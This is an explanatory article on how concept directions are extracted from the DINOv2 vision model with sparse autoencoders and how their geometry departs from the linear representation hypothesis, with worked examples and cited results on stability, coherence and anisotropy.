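# The geometry of concept directions in vision models

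## What is a concept direction in a vision model?

A concept direction is a direction in a neural network's activation space that represents one concept. In a vision model, a network that takes images as input, the concept may be "rabbit", "vertical lines" or "edge of an object". The model turns every image into long lists of numbers called activations, each for one part of the image at one layer of the network. The further an activation extends along a concept direction, the more of the concept it contains.

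Researchers can now extract thousands of these directions from a model and study how they are arranged. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted 32,000 directions from DINOv2, a widely used image model from Meta, and found that their arrangement differs from what the standard theory predicts. It is still unclear how much of that arrangement comes from the model and how much from the extraction method.

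### Patches, tokens and activations

DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into square patches of fixed size. A linear map converts the pixels of each patch into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and the network adds numbers that mark the patch's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a self-attention step mixes information between the vectors, and a feedforward step transforms each vector separately. A token is the unit that carries one vector through the stack.

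Fel and colleagues used the Base size of DINOv2 with registers. Its patches measure 14 by 14 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 patch tokens. A class token (cls) summarizes the whole image, and four register tokens bring the total to 261. Each token has 768 numbers, so the model produces about 200,000 numbers per image at each layer. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor whose largest version has 16-pixel patches and 4,096 numbers per token, again with four registers.

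Registers were introduced to remove outlier tokens from large vision transformers. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that around 2% of the tokens in these models had about ten times the usual length. These outliers appeared on plain background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. A linear classifier could identify a token's position in the image in 41.7% of cases for ordinary tokens, but only 22.8% for outliers. However, it could identify the type of aircraft in a photograph in 79.1% of cases from a single outlier, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to use uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. They added blank tokens, called registers, to take over that role, and the outliers disappeared. One register was enough to clear the visible artefacts,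 though they settled on four. In DINOv2, the outliers occur only in models of Large size and above. The Base model has none, but Fel and colleagues still found hundreds of concepts that are active only on its registers, for properties such as lighting or motion blur.

DINOv2 is self-supervised, meaning that its training task comes from the images themselves rather than from labels. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (*DINOv2*, 2023) collected 142 million images and trained two networks, a student and a teacher. The two receive different crops of the same image, and each converts its class token into a list of scores. Training adjusts the student's scores to match the teacher's. A second task hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for those patches. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. Another term in the objective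 pushes the class-token vectors of different images apart, so the training itself favours a certain geometry. Oquab and colleagues trained their largest network this way and then trained the smaller ones, including Base, to imitate it.

### Reading a concept from an activation

An activation of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, or a vector (an arrow) from the origin to that point. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing it by the product of their lengths gives the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 for opposite ones. A subspace is a flat part of the space that passes through the origin, like a line or a plane in three dimensions.

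A linear probe takes the dot product of an activation with a learned list of weights, one list for each answer it can give. Researchers train the weights for a task and leave the model unchanged. Oquab and colleagues trained a probe on the frozen Base model to sort photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet-1k, a standard benchmark, and it chose the right category 84.5% of the time. A result like this shows that the information is present and linearly readable, but not that the model's later computation uses it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates claims about the formation of a representation from claims about its use, and only an intervention on the activations can support a claim about use.

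A small example shows how reading works and where it goes wrong. Suppose a space of two dimensions holds two concept directions of length 1: r = (1, 0) for "rabbit" and b = (0, 1) for "brown". A token with 3 units of rabbit and 2 units of brown has the activation

a = 3r + 2b = (3, 2).

The dot product a · r is 3, and a · b is 2. Because the directions are orthogonal, each dot product gives the exact amount.

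Now tilt the brown direction towards the rabbit direction until their cosine is 0.3, which puts it at b = (0.3, 0.954). The same amounts now give a = (3.6, 1.908). The rabbit reading rises to 3.6 and the brown reading to 2.9. Each has picked up 0.3 times the amount of the other concept, and this surplus is interference. For any number of concepts with directions of length 1,

reading of i = amount of i + sum over all other concepts j of (amount of j × cosine between i and j).

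A cosine of −0.3 would instead lower the readings to 2.4 and 1.1. With a cosine of 0.3, a token with 3 units of rabbit and no brown still produces a brown reading of 0.9.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls it simultaneous interference when both concepts are present and distort each other's amounts, and alternating interference when one is present and leaves a false trace of the other. How often each occurs depends on how rare the concepts are. If two unrelated concepts each appear in 1% of tokens, both appear in about 1 token out of 10,000, while exactly one appears in about 200. Rare concepts therefore seldom distort each other's amounts, and their interference is mostly faint false traces, which a threshold can remove.

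Interference also depends on how a concept is read out. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point out in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the probe for a concept need not equal the direction that represents it. In the tilted example, the probe (1, −0.314) is orthogonal to the brown direction and returns exactly 3 units of rabbit, and the probe (0, 1.048) is orthogonal to the rabbit direction and returns exactly 2 units of brown. This method stops working once concepts outnumber dimensions, because in general no vector is then orthogonal to all the other directions.

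### More concepts than dimensions

The simplest way to avoid interference would be to give each concept its own neuron, which here means one of the 768 coordinates of an activation. Some neurons come close to this, such as those that respond to curves in the early layers of InceptionV1, an older image network. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One concept per neuron would also limit the model to 768 concepts, which is few for a model that supports both recognizing bird species and estimating depth.

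The individual coordinates of a transformer's activations also have no special meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment. If we apply any invertible linear map, such as a rotation, to the activations and undo it in the weights that come next, the outputs stay the same, but every coordinate now holds something different. A researcher who wants to know what such a network represents therefore has to look at directions in general, not just the coordinate axes.

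In superposition, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite orthogonal. This works only when few concepts are active at once. For example, three concepts can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair a cosine of −0.5. If one concept is active at strength 3, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives readings of 3, −1.5 and −1.5, and discarding the negative values recovers the exact strengths. If two are active at strengths 3 and 2, the readings are 2, 0.5 and −2.5, so the same method identifies the right concepts but gives the wrong strengths. If all three are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no concept can be recovered.

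Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They trained networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the trained network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

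A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with n. Suppose there are m concepts, at most k of them are active at once, and a linear probe must recover each one to within a small error. Garg and colleagues show that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and they prove that this is close to the minimum. Squaring the number of concepts therefore doubles the number of dimensions needed, while doubling the number active at once quadruples it. If non-linear readouts are allowed, the requirement drops to about k log(m/k).

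### The linear representation hypothesis

These ideas combine into the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that activations are sparse sums of many nearly orthogonal concept directions. Fel and colleagues write it as

a = zD,

where a is an activation of d numbers, D is the dictionary, a matrix whose c rows are the concept directions or "atoms", each of length 1, and z is the code, a list of c weights giving the amount of each atom. The hypothesis has three conditions:

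- Overcompleteness: there are many more atoms than dimensions (c ≫ d).
- Near-orthogonality: the coherence of the dictionary, which is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, stays below some small number ε.
- Sparsity: at most k of the weights are non-zero, with k far smaller than c.

Their own dictionary for DINOv2 has 32,000 atoms (c) for 768 dimensions (d), or about 42 atoms per dimension, and uses eight atoms per token (k). They obtained it with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few atoms at a time.

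The atoms should therefore be spread evenly, with cosines between them clustered around zero and no region of the space containing many similar atoms. There should also be no nearly opposite pairs, because coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms, and a single pair with a cosine near −1 brings it close to its maximum of 1. Atoms chosen for their usefulness in a task should be no more aligned with one another than a random set. Fel and colleagues compare this ideal to identical electric charges on a sphere, which repel one another until they are as far apart as possible.

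A dictionary can fail this test without refuting the whole hypothesis. According to Garg and colleagues, linear readout requires each concept's direction to be nearly orthogonal to the probes of the other concepts, but the directions may be highly correlated with one another, within limits set by the lengths of the vectors. Crowded or opposed atoms are therefore evidence against near-orthogonal directions, but they do not show that the concepts cannot be read out linearly. Other formulations do not single out orthogonality. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which concerns language models, requires a sparse code with no negative weights and a "well-behaved" matrix of directions.

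It is also unclear what would refute the hypothesis as a whole, since the definition fixes neither ε nor k. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, on which they represent some that way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question is not one of those the network represents as directions. Test results also depend heavily on how one defines the concept. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes told black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to specify the model, the place in the model, the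 feature and the data.

### From probes to a dictionary

In 2013, research on word vectors found that the step from "king" to "queen" is close to the step from "man" to "woman". In 2016, Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers on the layers of image networks and found that categories were easier to separate in deeper layers. Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. A researcher collects pictures that show a concept, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of other pictures, and keeps the direction the classifier learns. This method moved the field on from heatmaps, which show where in an image a model responds but not what it computes there. In 2022, work on superposition by Elhage and colleagues gave researchers a reason to look for far more directions than a model has dimensions. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used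 the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Only one of the studies they tabulate as examples or counterexamples includes a vision model. It is a counterexample, in which DINOv2 represented handwritten digits by closeness to central points rather than by directions.

Fel and colleagues took the hypothesis as their working baseline, compared the 32,000 atoms with the geometry it implies, and reported three departures. The atoms spread unevenly, clustering in some parts of the space and leaving others sparse or empty. A small number form antipodal pairs, with a cosine near −1, and many of these pairs represent opposed properties such as white shirts and black shirts. The atoms that matter most for a given task, such as marking out objects or estimating depth, point in more similar directions than randomly chosen atoms and concentrate in a low-dimensional subspace.

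## How are concept directions found?

Researchers find concept directions by looking for a dictionary that can rebuild a model's activations from a small number of parts. They pass many images through the model and stack the activations in a matrix A, with one row per token. They then choose a code matrix Z and a dictionary D so that the product ZD comes as close to A as possible. Formally, they minimize

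‖A − ZD‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and those of ZD. Each row of Z is the code for one token. The name for this problem is dictionary learning.

### One problem with different constraints

Minimizing the reconstruction error does not determine a unique dictionary. For any invertible matrix M, ZD = (ZM⁻¹)(MD), so mixing the atoms and adjusting the codes to compensate gives the same reconstruction. A method therefore needs constraints on Z, D or both. As Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) explain in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, most methods that extract concepts without labels solve this same reconstruction problem and differ only in their constraints.

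| Method | Codes (rows of Z) | Atoms (rows of D) |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | a single 1, all others 0 | free |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | free, may be negative | orthogonal, length 1 |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | no negative weights | no negative entries |
| Archetypal analysis | no negative weights, sum of 1 | weighted averages of real activations |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | output of an encoder, none negative, few non-zero | free, usually length 1 |
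| Archetypal SAE | as for an SAE | weighted averages of real activations |

K-means assigns each token to one atom, the centre of its cluster. A token that shows brown rabbit fur cannot be part "rabbit" and part "brown", so the dictionary needs a separate atom for brown rabbits. PCA allows mixtures, but its atoms are orthogonal, so they cannot outnumber the 768 dimensions, and a typical token uses nearly all the atoms. NMF builds each token only by adding parts, but it requires activations without negative entries, so researchers often use the variants semi-NMF and convex NMF. Archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994, describes each token as a mixture of extreme examples, with non-negative weights that sum to one.

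An SAE can have far more atoms than dimensions and limits how many of them each token uses. Of these methods, it comes closest to the linear representation hypothesis. It also trains on small batches, so it can handle hundreds of millions of tokens. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that shares some authors with the DINOv2 study, compared methods on four vision models. SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately than semi-NMF and convex NMF at the same sparsity.

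### How a sparse autoencoder works

The token from the earlier example has activation a = (3, 2). An SAE with four atoms encodes it and may use two atoms per token (k = 2). For each atom, the encoder has a list of weights and a constant called the bias. To score an atom, it multiplies each activation entry by the matching weight, adds up the products, and adds the bias. In this example, each atom's encoder weights equal the atom itself, to keep the arithmetic short.

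| Atom | Direction | Bias | Score | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | (1, 0) | −0.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| brown | (0, 1) | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| fur | (0.6, 0.8) | −2.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| sky | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.1 | −1.3 | 0 |

1. The encoder computes the four scores. For "fur", the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 − 2.6 = 0.8.
2. A function called ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, which removes "sky". Because codes cannot be negative, two opposed concepts need an atom each, even if both lie on one line.
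3. The TopK rule keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which removes "fur". The code is z = (2.8, 1.9, 0, 0).
4. The decoder multiplies each atom by its code and adds the results: 2.8 × (1, 0) + 1.9 × (0, 1) = (2.8, 1.9).
5. The loss is the squared error. The reconstruction misses the activation by (0.2, 0.1), so the loss is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

Training then changes the encoder and the atoms to reduce the loss. Each atom moves in proportion to its code times the error. For this token, the rabbit atom moves by 2.8 × (0.2, 0.1) = (0.56, 0.28) times a small learning rate, and the fur and sky atoms do not move.

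SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The oldest kind adds an L1 penalty to the loss, which grows with the sum of the codes. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold and sets codes below it to zero. The DINOv2 dictionary uses BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2024. It keeps the largest codes across a whole batch of tokens, and k sets the average number kept per token. With two tokens and k = 2, it keeps the four largest codes. If one token has codes of 2.8, 1.9 and 0.8 and the other has 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the first token keeps three codes and the second keeps one. Complicated patches can therefore use more atoms than plain ones.

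In a trained SAE, the encoder weights for a concept usually differ from its atom, just as a concept's probe can differ from its direction. Measurements on the dictionary describe only the atoms, and two concepts with similar atoms may still have quite different encoder weights.

### Why retraining gives different atoms

Two ordinary SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different atoms, so their dictionaries do not reflect only the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on language models, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the atoms of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine, once comparing encoder weights and once comparing the atoms themselves. An atom counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine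 of at least 0.7 each time. The SAEs shared 42% of 32,000 atoms for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% of 131,000 atoms for Llama 3 8B.

Comparing more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a single run had missed interpretable concepts that another run found. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the activation space, rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

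They attribute the differences to the loss not being convex. It has many local minima, and the starting point influences which one training reaches. To see how this can happen in the small example, suppose that in another run the brown atom starts at (0.3, 0.954) and the codes are the same. The reconstruction becomes (3.37, 1.81), so the error is now (−0.37, 0.19). The same token pushes the rabbit atom in a different direction because the brown atom is in a different place. Fel, Lubana and colleagues make the general point by splitting the update into two terms. ZᵀA pulls atoms towards the activations that use them, while −ZᵀZD depends on the current dictionary, and so at first on the seed. They suggest that the second term could explain both the instability and the tendency of atoms to drift away from the data.

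Overlap also depends on the size of the dictionary. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, it fell as they added atoms or allowed more active atoms per token, and rose with longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with only 15 atoms five times, and on average 93.3% of the atoms matched, but that dictionary is far smaller than one with 32,000 atoms.

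### Archetypal SAEs

An archetypal SAE requires each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the activations, so every atom lies inside the hull or on its boundary. For three activations at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 3), the hull is a triangle, and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give an atom at (2.5, 1.75), inside it. Fel, Lubana and colleagues chose this rule partly for stability and partly because testing a model along a direction unrelated to the data may not engage any of the model's real mechanisms.

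Averaging over every activation is impractical, because each atom would need one weight per token. They instead summarize the activations with k-means and average over the cluster centres, or centroids:

D = WC + Λ.

C contains the fixed centroids, and each row of W contains the learned weights for one atom. Because centroids are averages, they miss the extreme points of the data and their hull is too small. In the relaxed archetypal SAE, the small correction Λ lets each atom move a limited distance outside this hull. The encoder and sparsity rule are the same as in an ordinary SAE.

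To measure stability, they matched the atoms of two runs one to one and took the average cosine, so identical dictionaries score 1. They also measured how far atoms lie from the data, as 1 minus the average cosine between each atom and its closest real activation. The results for DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms, were:

| Method | R² | Stability | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
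| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

R² is the share of activation variance that the reconstruction captures. The relaxed archetypal SAE was about as stable as the NMF variants and reconstructed the activations almost as well as the TopK SAE. A stability of 0.542 could mean that half the atoms recur exactly and half are new, or that all of them recur approximately. Fel, Lubana and colleagues lean towards the first interpretation, which is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding of two distinct groups of atoms, matched and unmatched, in language models.

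Two other tests measured whether the atoms are meaningful. The first compared them with the directions that a classifier uses for its categories. With 32,000 atoms on a supervised vision transformer, the average cosine between a category's direction and its closest atom was 0.29 for the TopK SAE and 0.50 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. The second used synthetic collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether a single atom could indicate the presence of each object. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from 81% to 94%, though always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20. Both tests still favour the archetypal dictionaries, and neither depends on stability.

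### Constraint or starting point?

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue that the stability comes from the starting point instead of the convex hull. In the published code, each atom of an archetypal SAE starts exactly at one of the centroids, so two runs with the same centroids start with identical dictionaries, while two ordinary SAEs start with unrelated random ones. The archetypal SAEs could therefore agree after training simply because they started out the same.

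They tested this with the public example that accompanies the archetypal SAE, which uses DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits. The scores, converted to average cosines, were 0.57 for the ordinary TopK SAE and 0.76 for the archetypal SAE. An ordinary TopK SAE that started from the same centroids, but without the convex-hull constraint, scored 0.93. It also reconstructed the activations slightly better than the archetypal SAE, with an R² of 0.570 against 0.542.

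Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal SAEs random starting points, this time on Pythia 160M. The average cosine between an atom and its closest counterpart in the other run rose from about 0.12 at the start to about 0.65 after 50 million tokens. Ordinary SAEs had reached 0.83 by then, so the constraint had slowed the two runs' approach to a common dictionary. These results are evidence against the claim that the constraint causes the dictionaries to agree. It may still help elsewhere, because they tested only one image category and one layer of one language model, and did not vary the settings. The theory does not support the claim either. Fel, Lubana and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between two archetypal dictionaries, but for identical data it is so loose that any two such dictionaries satisfy it.

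Stability scores also depend on whether researchers first subtract the average activation. If all activations share a large component, vectors that otherwise differ still have a high cosine similarity. Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine similarity of 0.298 between pairs of DINOv2 centroids before subtracting the average and −0.001 afterwards. Fel, Lubana and colleagues report standardizing the activations, which would remove the shared component, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. The shared component could also raise the cosine similarities between atoms within a single dictionary, and so affect its measured geometry.

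### The DINOv2 dictionary

For the 32,000-atom dictionary, Fel and colleagues used an archetypal SAE with these settings:

- Data: 1.4 million ImageNet images, including altered copies. At 261 tokens per image, this comes to about 365 million tokens.
- Centroids: 128,000, found with k-means.
- Atoms: 32,000, each a weighted average of centroids.
- Sparsity: BatchTopK with eight active codes per token.
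- Training: 50 epochs, or passes through the data.
- Result: an R² above 88%.

Using the centroids instead of all 365 million tokens reduces the number of weights from about 12 trillion to about 4 billion.

Fel and colleagues chose this method for its stability, but the stability figure of 0.927 comes from a dictionary one sixteenth the size, with about 200 atoms active per token instead of eight. In Paulo and Belrose's language models, the overlap between runs fell with more atoms and rose with fewer active ones, so it is hard to say how stable the larger dictionary is. It is also unclear how the larger dictionary was initialized, because Fel and colleagues say this was done at random, but the published archetypal code starts from centroids. This matters for any claim about how the geometry changed during training.

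An R² of 88% leaves up to 12% of the variance unexplained. An SAE raises its R² most by capturing common or strong signals, so it can miss rare concepts. A concept that appears in one token out of 10,000, and there accounts for as much variance as an entire average token, contributes only about 0.01% of the total. The missing 12% could include about 1,200 such concepts. The SAE can also miss weak signals spread across many tokens and any structure that eight atoms cannot express. A linear probe trained on the original activations can still use this information, even though no atom represents it.

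The reconstruction error also varies across tokens. It was highest on the class token in an archetypal SAE that Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained on the same DINOv2 model. Because the class token is only one of 261 tokens, reconstructing it poorly barely affects the overall R². Only one concept in the 32,000-atom dictionary is active exclusively on the class token, compared with hundreds on the registers. The SAE's poor reconstruction of the class token could explain part of that gap.

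### Geometry in D, use in Z

The dictionary D contains the geometry, meaning the angles between atoms and how many dimensions they effectively fill. The codes Z record how often each concept is active, how strongly, and with which others. Neither determines the other. For example, the atoms for "rabbit ear" and "fox ear" could point in similar directions yet almost never be active on the same token, while those for "rabbit" and "brown" could be at right angles and often be active together.

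Measurements on D usually count every atom equally, so an atom active on a handful of tokens has as much influence as one active on millions. Measurements on Z depend on the choice of images. More than a hundred of ImageNet's thousand categories are dog breeds, so dog concepts are more frequent there than they would be in street photographs. The extraction method also affects D and Z differently, since the convex hull restricts the atoms directly while BatchTopK determines how many codes are nonzero. Evidence for uneven spread and opposite pairs comes from D, and evidence about which concepts occur together comes from Z. Fel and colleagues estimate how much a concept matters for a task by multiplying its average code, from Z, by the dot product of its atom, from D, with the weights of the task's probe.

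## How unevenly are the directions spread?

The 32,000 atoms of the DINOv2 dictionary lie closer together than random vectors do. Researchers call this anisotropy, but they also use the word when activations share a common direction or vary mostly along a few dimensions. Each of these three properties can occur without the other two.

### Three meanings of anisotropy

To measure a shared direction, researchers draw two activations at random, compute their cosine, and average over many draws. If u₁, …, uₙ are the activations scaled to length 1, the result is

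mean cosine = ‖(u₁ + … + uₙ) / n‖²,

the squared length of their average. (The formula includes the cosine of each vector with itself, which hardly matters when n is large.) The mean cosine is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and 0 if they cancel out.

To measure how few dimensions the activations vary along, researchers first subtract the average activation. They then find the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, as in PCA, and note the share pᵢ of the variance along each. The effective rank converts these shares into a number of dimensions:

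effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

It is 768 if 768 directions have equal shares, and 1 if a single direction has all the variance.

Crowding among atoms shows up in the distribution of the cosines Dᵢ · Dⱼ over all pairs of atoms, both in its width and in the number of pairs with cosines far from zero. The average cosine can miss crowding because the positive cosines of close pairs can cancel the negative cosines of opposite pairs.

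Three small cases in two dimensions show that these measures can disagree:

| Case | Activations | Atoms | Mean cosine | Effective rank | Close pairs of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1), (10, −1) | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), used after subtracting the average | 0.995 | 2.00 | none |
| Few dimensions | (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | the same four | 0 | 1.06 | none |
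| Crowded atoms | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | the same four, plus (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1) | 0 | 2.00 | three, with cosines of 0.98 to 0.995 |

In the last case, four atoms already rebuild the activations exactly, so the crowding comes from the dictionary alone.

Rank measures need particular care, because papers use the same names for different formulas. Suppose four directions hold 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the variance, and p₁ is the largest share:

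| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the entropy | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) | 3.4 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 2.9 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the variance | count | 4 |
| Stable rank of the activations | 1 / p₁ | 2 |
| Stable rank of their covariance matrix | Σ pᵢ² / p₁² | 1.4 |

Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-I*, use "effective rank" for the first of these formulas. *A Patch is More Than a Token* (2026), which concerns DINOv3, uses it for the participation ratio, and *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it for the number of directions needed to account for a set share of the variance. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore not comparable without checking the formula. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) write in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* that some conclusions in language-model research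 also depend on brittle measures, and that researchers have recently questioned whether anisotropy is a defect at all.

### What an even spread would look like

The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.036 for 768 dimensions. A set of 32,000 such vectors has about 512 million pairs. The most extreme pair lies about six standard deviations from zero, so the set's coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its vectors, is about 0.21.

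A better arrangement can lower this, but only to a point. The Welch bound states that c unit vectors in d dimensions have a coherence of at least

√((c − d) / (d(c − 1))),

which is also about 0.036 here. The bound exists because vectors that outnumber the dimensions must overlap. The squared cosines of all ordered pairs, including each vector with itself, add up to at least c²/d. Removing the self-pairs and averaging gives the square of the Welch bound, and the largest absolute cosine cannot be smaller than this typical value. A set reaches the bound only if every pair has the same absolute cosine.

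A Grassmannian frame is an arrangement with the lowest achievable coherence. No formula gives one for 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, so Fel and colleagues searched for an approximation. They adapted an existing iterative algorithm to run on a graphics processor and reached a coherence of 0.0659. One solution took six hours to compute.

| Arrangement | Root-mean-square cosine | Largest absolute cosine | Origin of the figures |
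|---|---|---|---|
| Random unit vectors | 0.0361 | about 0.21 | calculated from c and d |
| Welch bound | 0.0356 | 0.0356 | calculated from c and d |
| Approximate Grassmannian frame | at least 0.0356 | 0.0659 | largest cosine from Fel and colleagues, minimum calculated |

The root-mean-square column shows that random vectors are already close to optimal on average. The frame improves on them mainly by avoiding the largest absolute cosines. In a random set, about 7% of pairs, or some 35 million, have an absolute cosine above 0.0659, while no pairs in the frame do.

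### Cosines and singular values in the DINOv2 dictionary

The DINOv2 dictionary is spread less evenly than the random set, whereas the frame is spread more evenly. Fel and colleagues found that most pairs of atoms are weakly correlated, but the distribution of cosines has a flatter peak and heavier tails than either baseline. The negative tail includes the antipodal pairs. A non-negligible share of the atoms form tight clusters, including the atoms important for a single task.

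They also computed the dictionary's singular values, which measure how strongly the atoms, taken together, extend along each of 768 perpendicular directions. The squares of the singular values add up to the number of atoms, so in a perfectly even dictionary each singular value would be √(32,000/768), or about 6.5. In theory, the values for random vectors range from about 5.5 to 7.5. The values for the DINOv2 dictionary fall much more sharply than those of either baseline, so many atoms lie along some directions and few or none along others.

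The heavy tails and the falling singular values are not independent evidence. The participation ratio of the squared singular values equals c² divided by the sum of all squared cosines, again counting self-pairs. For random vectors, the root-mean-square cosine is 0.036 and the participation ratio is about 750. The ratio would drop to about 395 if the root-mean-square cosine rose to 0.05, and to about 100 if it rose to 0.1. Any general widening of the cosine distribution therefore also changes the singular values. The singular value curve still helps distinguish general crowding from a few isolated clusters, because one tight cluster adds one large singular value and leaves most of the others almost unchanged.

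Random unit vectors show what an even spread looks like, but the dictionary did not necessarily start out evenly spread. Fel and colleagues describe it as starting at random and becoming more coherent in training. The atoms of an archetypal SAE are averages of centroids, though, so if the starting weights are spread over thousands of centroids, all the atoms begin close to the overall average and may be crowded from the outset. A baseline closer to the method would be 32,000 real activations drawn at random and scaled to length 1, because these already contain whatever unevenness the model produces.

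### Hoyer scores

A different question is whether the atoms line up with individual neurons. The Hoyer score of a vector x with d entries is usually defined as

(√d − Σ|xᵢ| / ‖x‖) / (√d − 1).

The score is 1 if only one entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries have the same size. With four entries, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0.

Fel and colleagues found scores far below 1, so each concept is distributed over many neurons. They found scores slightly above 0.202, the value they give for vectors with random Gaussian entries. But 0.202 is the limit as the number of dimensions grows. With 768 dimensions, the formula above gives about 0.210 for a random vector, so a very small excess over 0.202 would mean little.

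Low Hoyer scores can occur with any amount of crowding. In a dictionary of 32,000 copies of one random vector, every atom would have a low score, even though all the atoms point the same way.

### Do concepts that occur together have similar directions?

One possible reason for the crowding is that the model gives similar directions to concepts that often appear together. Fel and colleagues tested this by comparing two matrices. ZᵀZ measures the co-activation of each pair of atoms by summing the product of their codes over all tokens, and DDᵀ contains the cosines between atoms. The correlation between the matrices was 0.28, so co-activation accounts for only about 8% of the variation in similarity.

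They also drew the strongest co-activation links on a two-dimensional UMAP map of the atoms. UMAP keeps close neighbours together but can distort larger distances. Many links ran between distant parts of the map, with no clear grouping.

Even the weak positive correlation may come partly from the method. Fel and colleagues point to an identity:

sum over all i and j of (ZᵀZ)ᵢⱼ × (DDᵀ)ᵢⱼ = ‖ZD‖² ≈ ‖A‖².

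The right-hand side is a squared length, so it is always positive, and they suggest that a positive link may be intrinsic to methods that reconstruct activations linearly. But the sum also pairs each atom with itself. In the earlier example, 3 units of rabbit and 2 units of brown with a cosine of 0.3 give a squared length of 16.6. The self-pairs contribute 9 + 4 = 13, and rabbit with brown contributes 3.6. With a cosine of −0.3, rabbit with brown contributes −3.6, but the total is still positive, at 9.4. Computing a correlation also involves subtracting each matrix's average, which the identity does not include. The identity therefore makes a positive correlation plausible but does not guarantee one for pairs of different atoms.

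The sign is still informative, because if limiting interference were the only constraint on a model, the directions of concepts that often occur together would be closer to right angles. In the DINOv2 dictionary, they tend to be slightly farther from right angles.

Fel and colleagues examined the eigenvalues of the co-activation matrix to look for groups of concepts that are active together. The eigenvalues declined smoothly, without the few dominant values or sudden gap that separate groups would produce. They fell more slowly than those of a random matrix with the same sparsity and total, and faster than those of a matrix with the real entries shuffled among the pairs. Co-activation is therefore not random, but it does not divide the concepts into clear modules.

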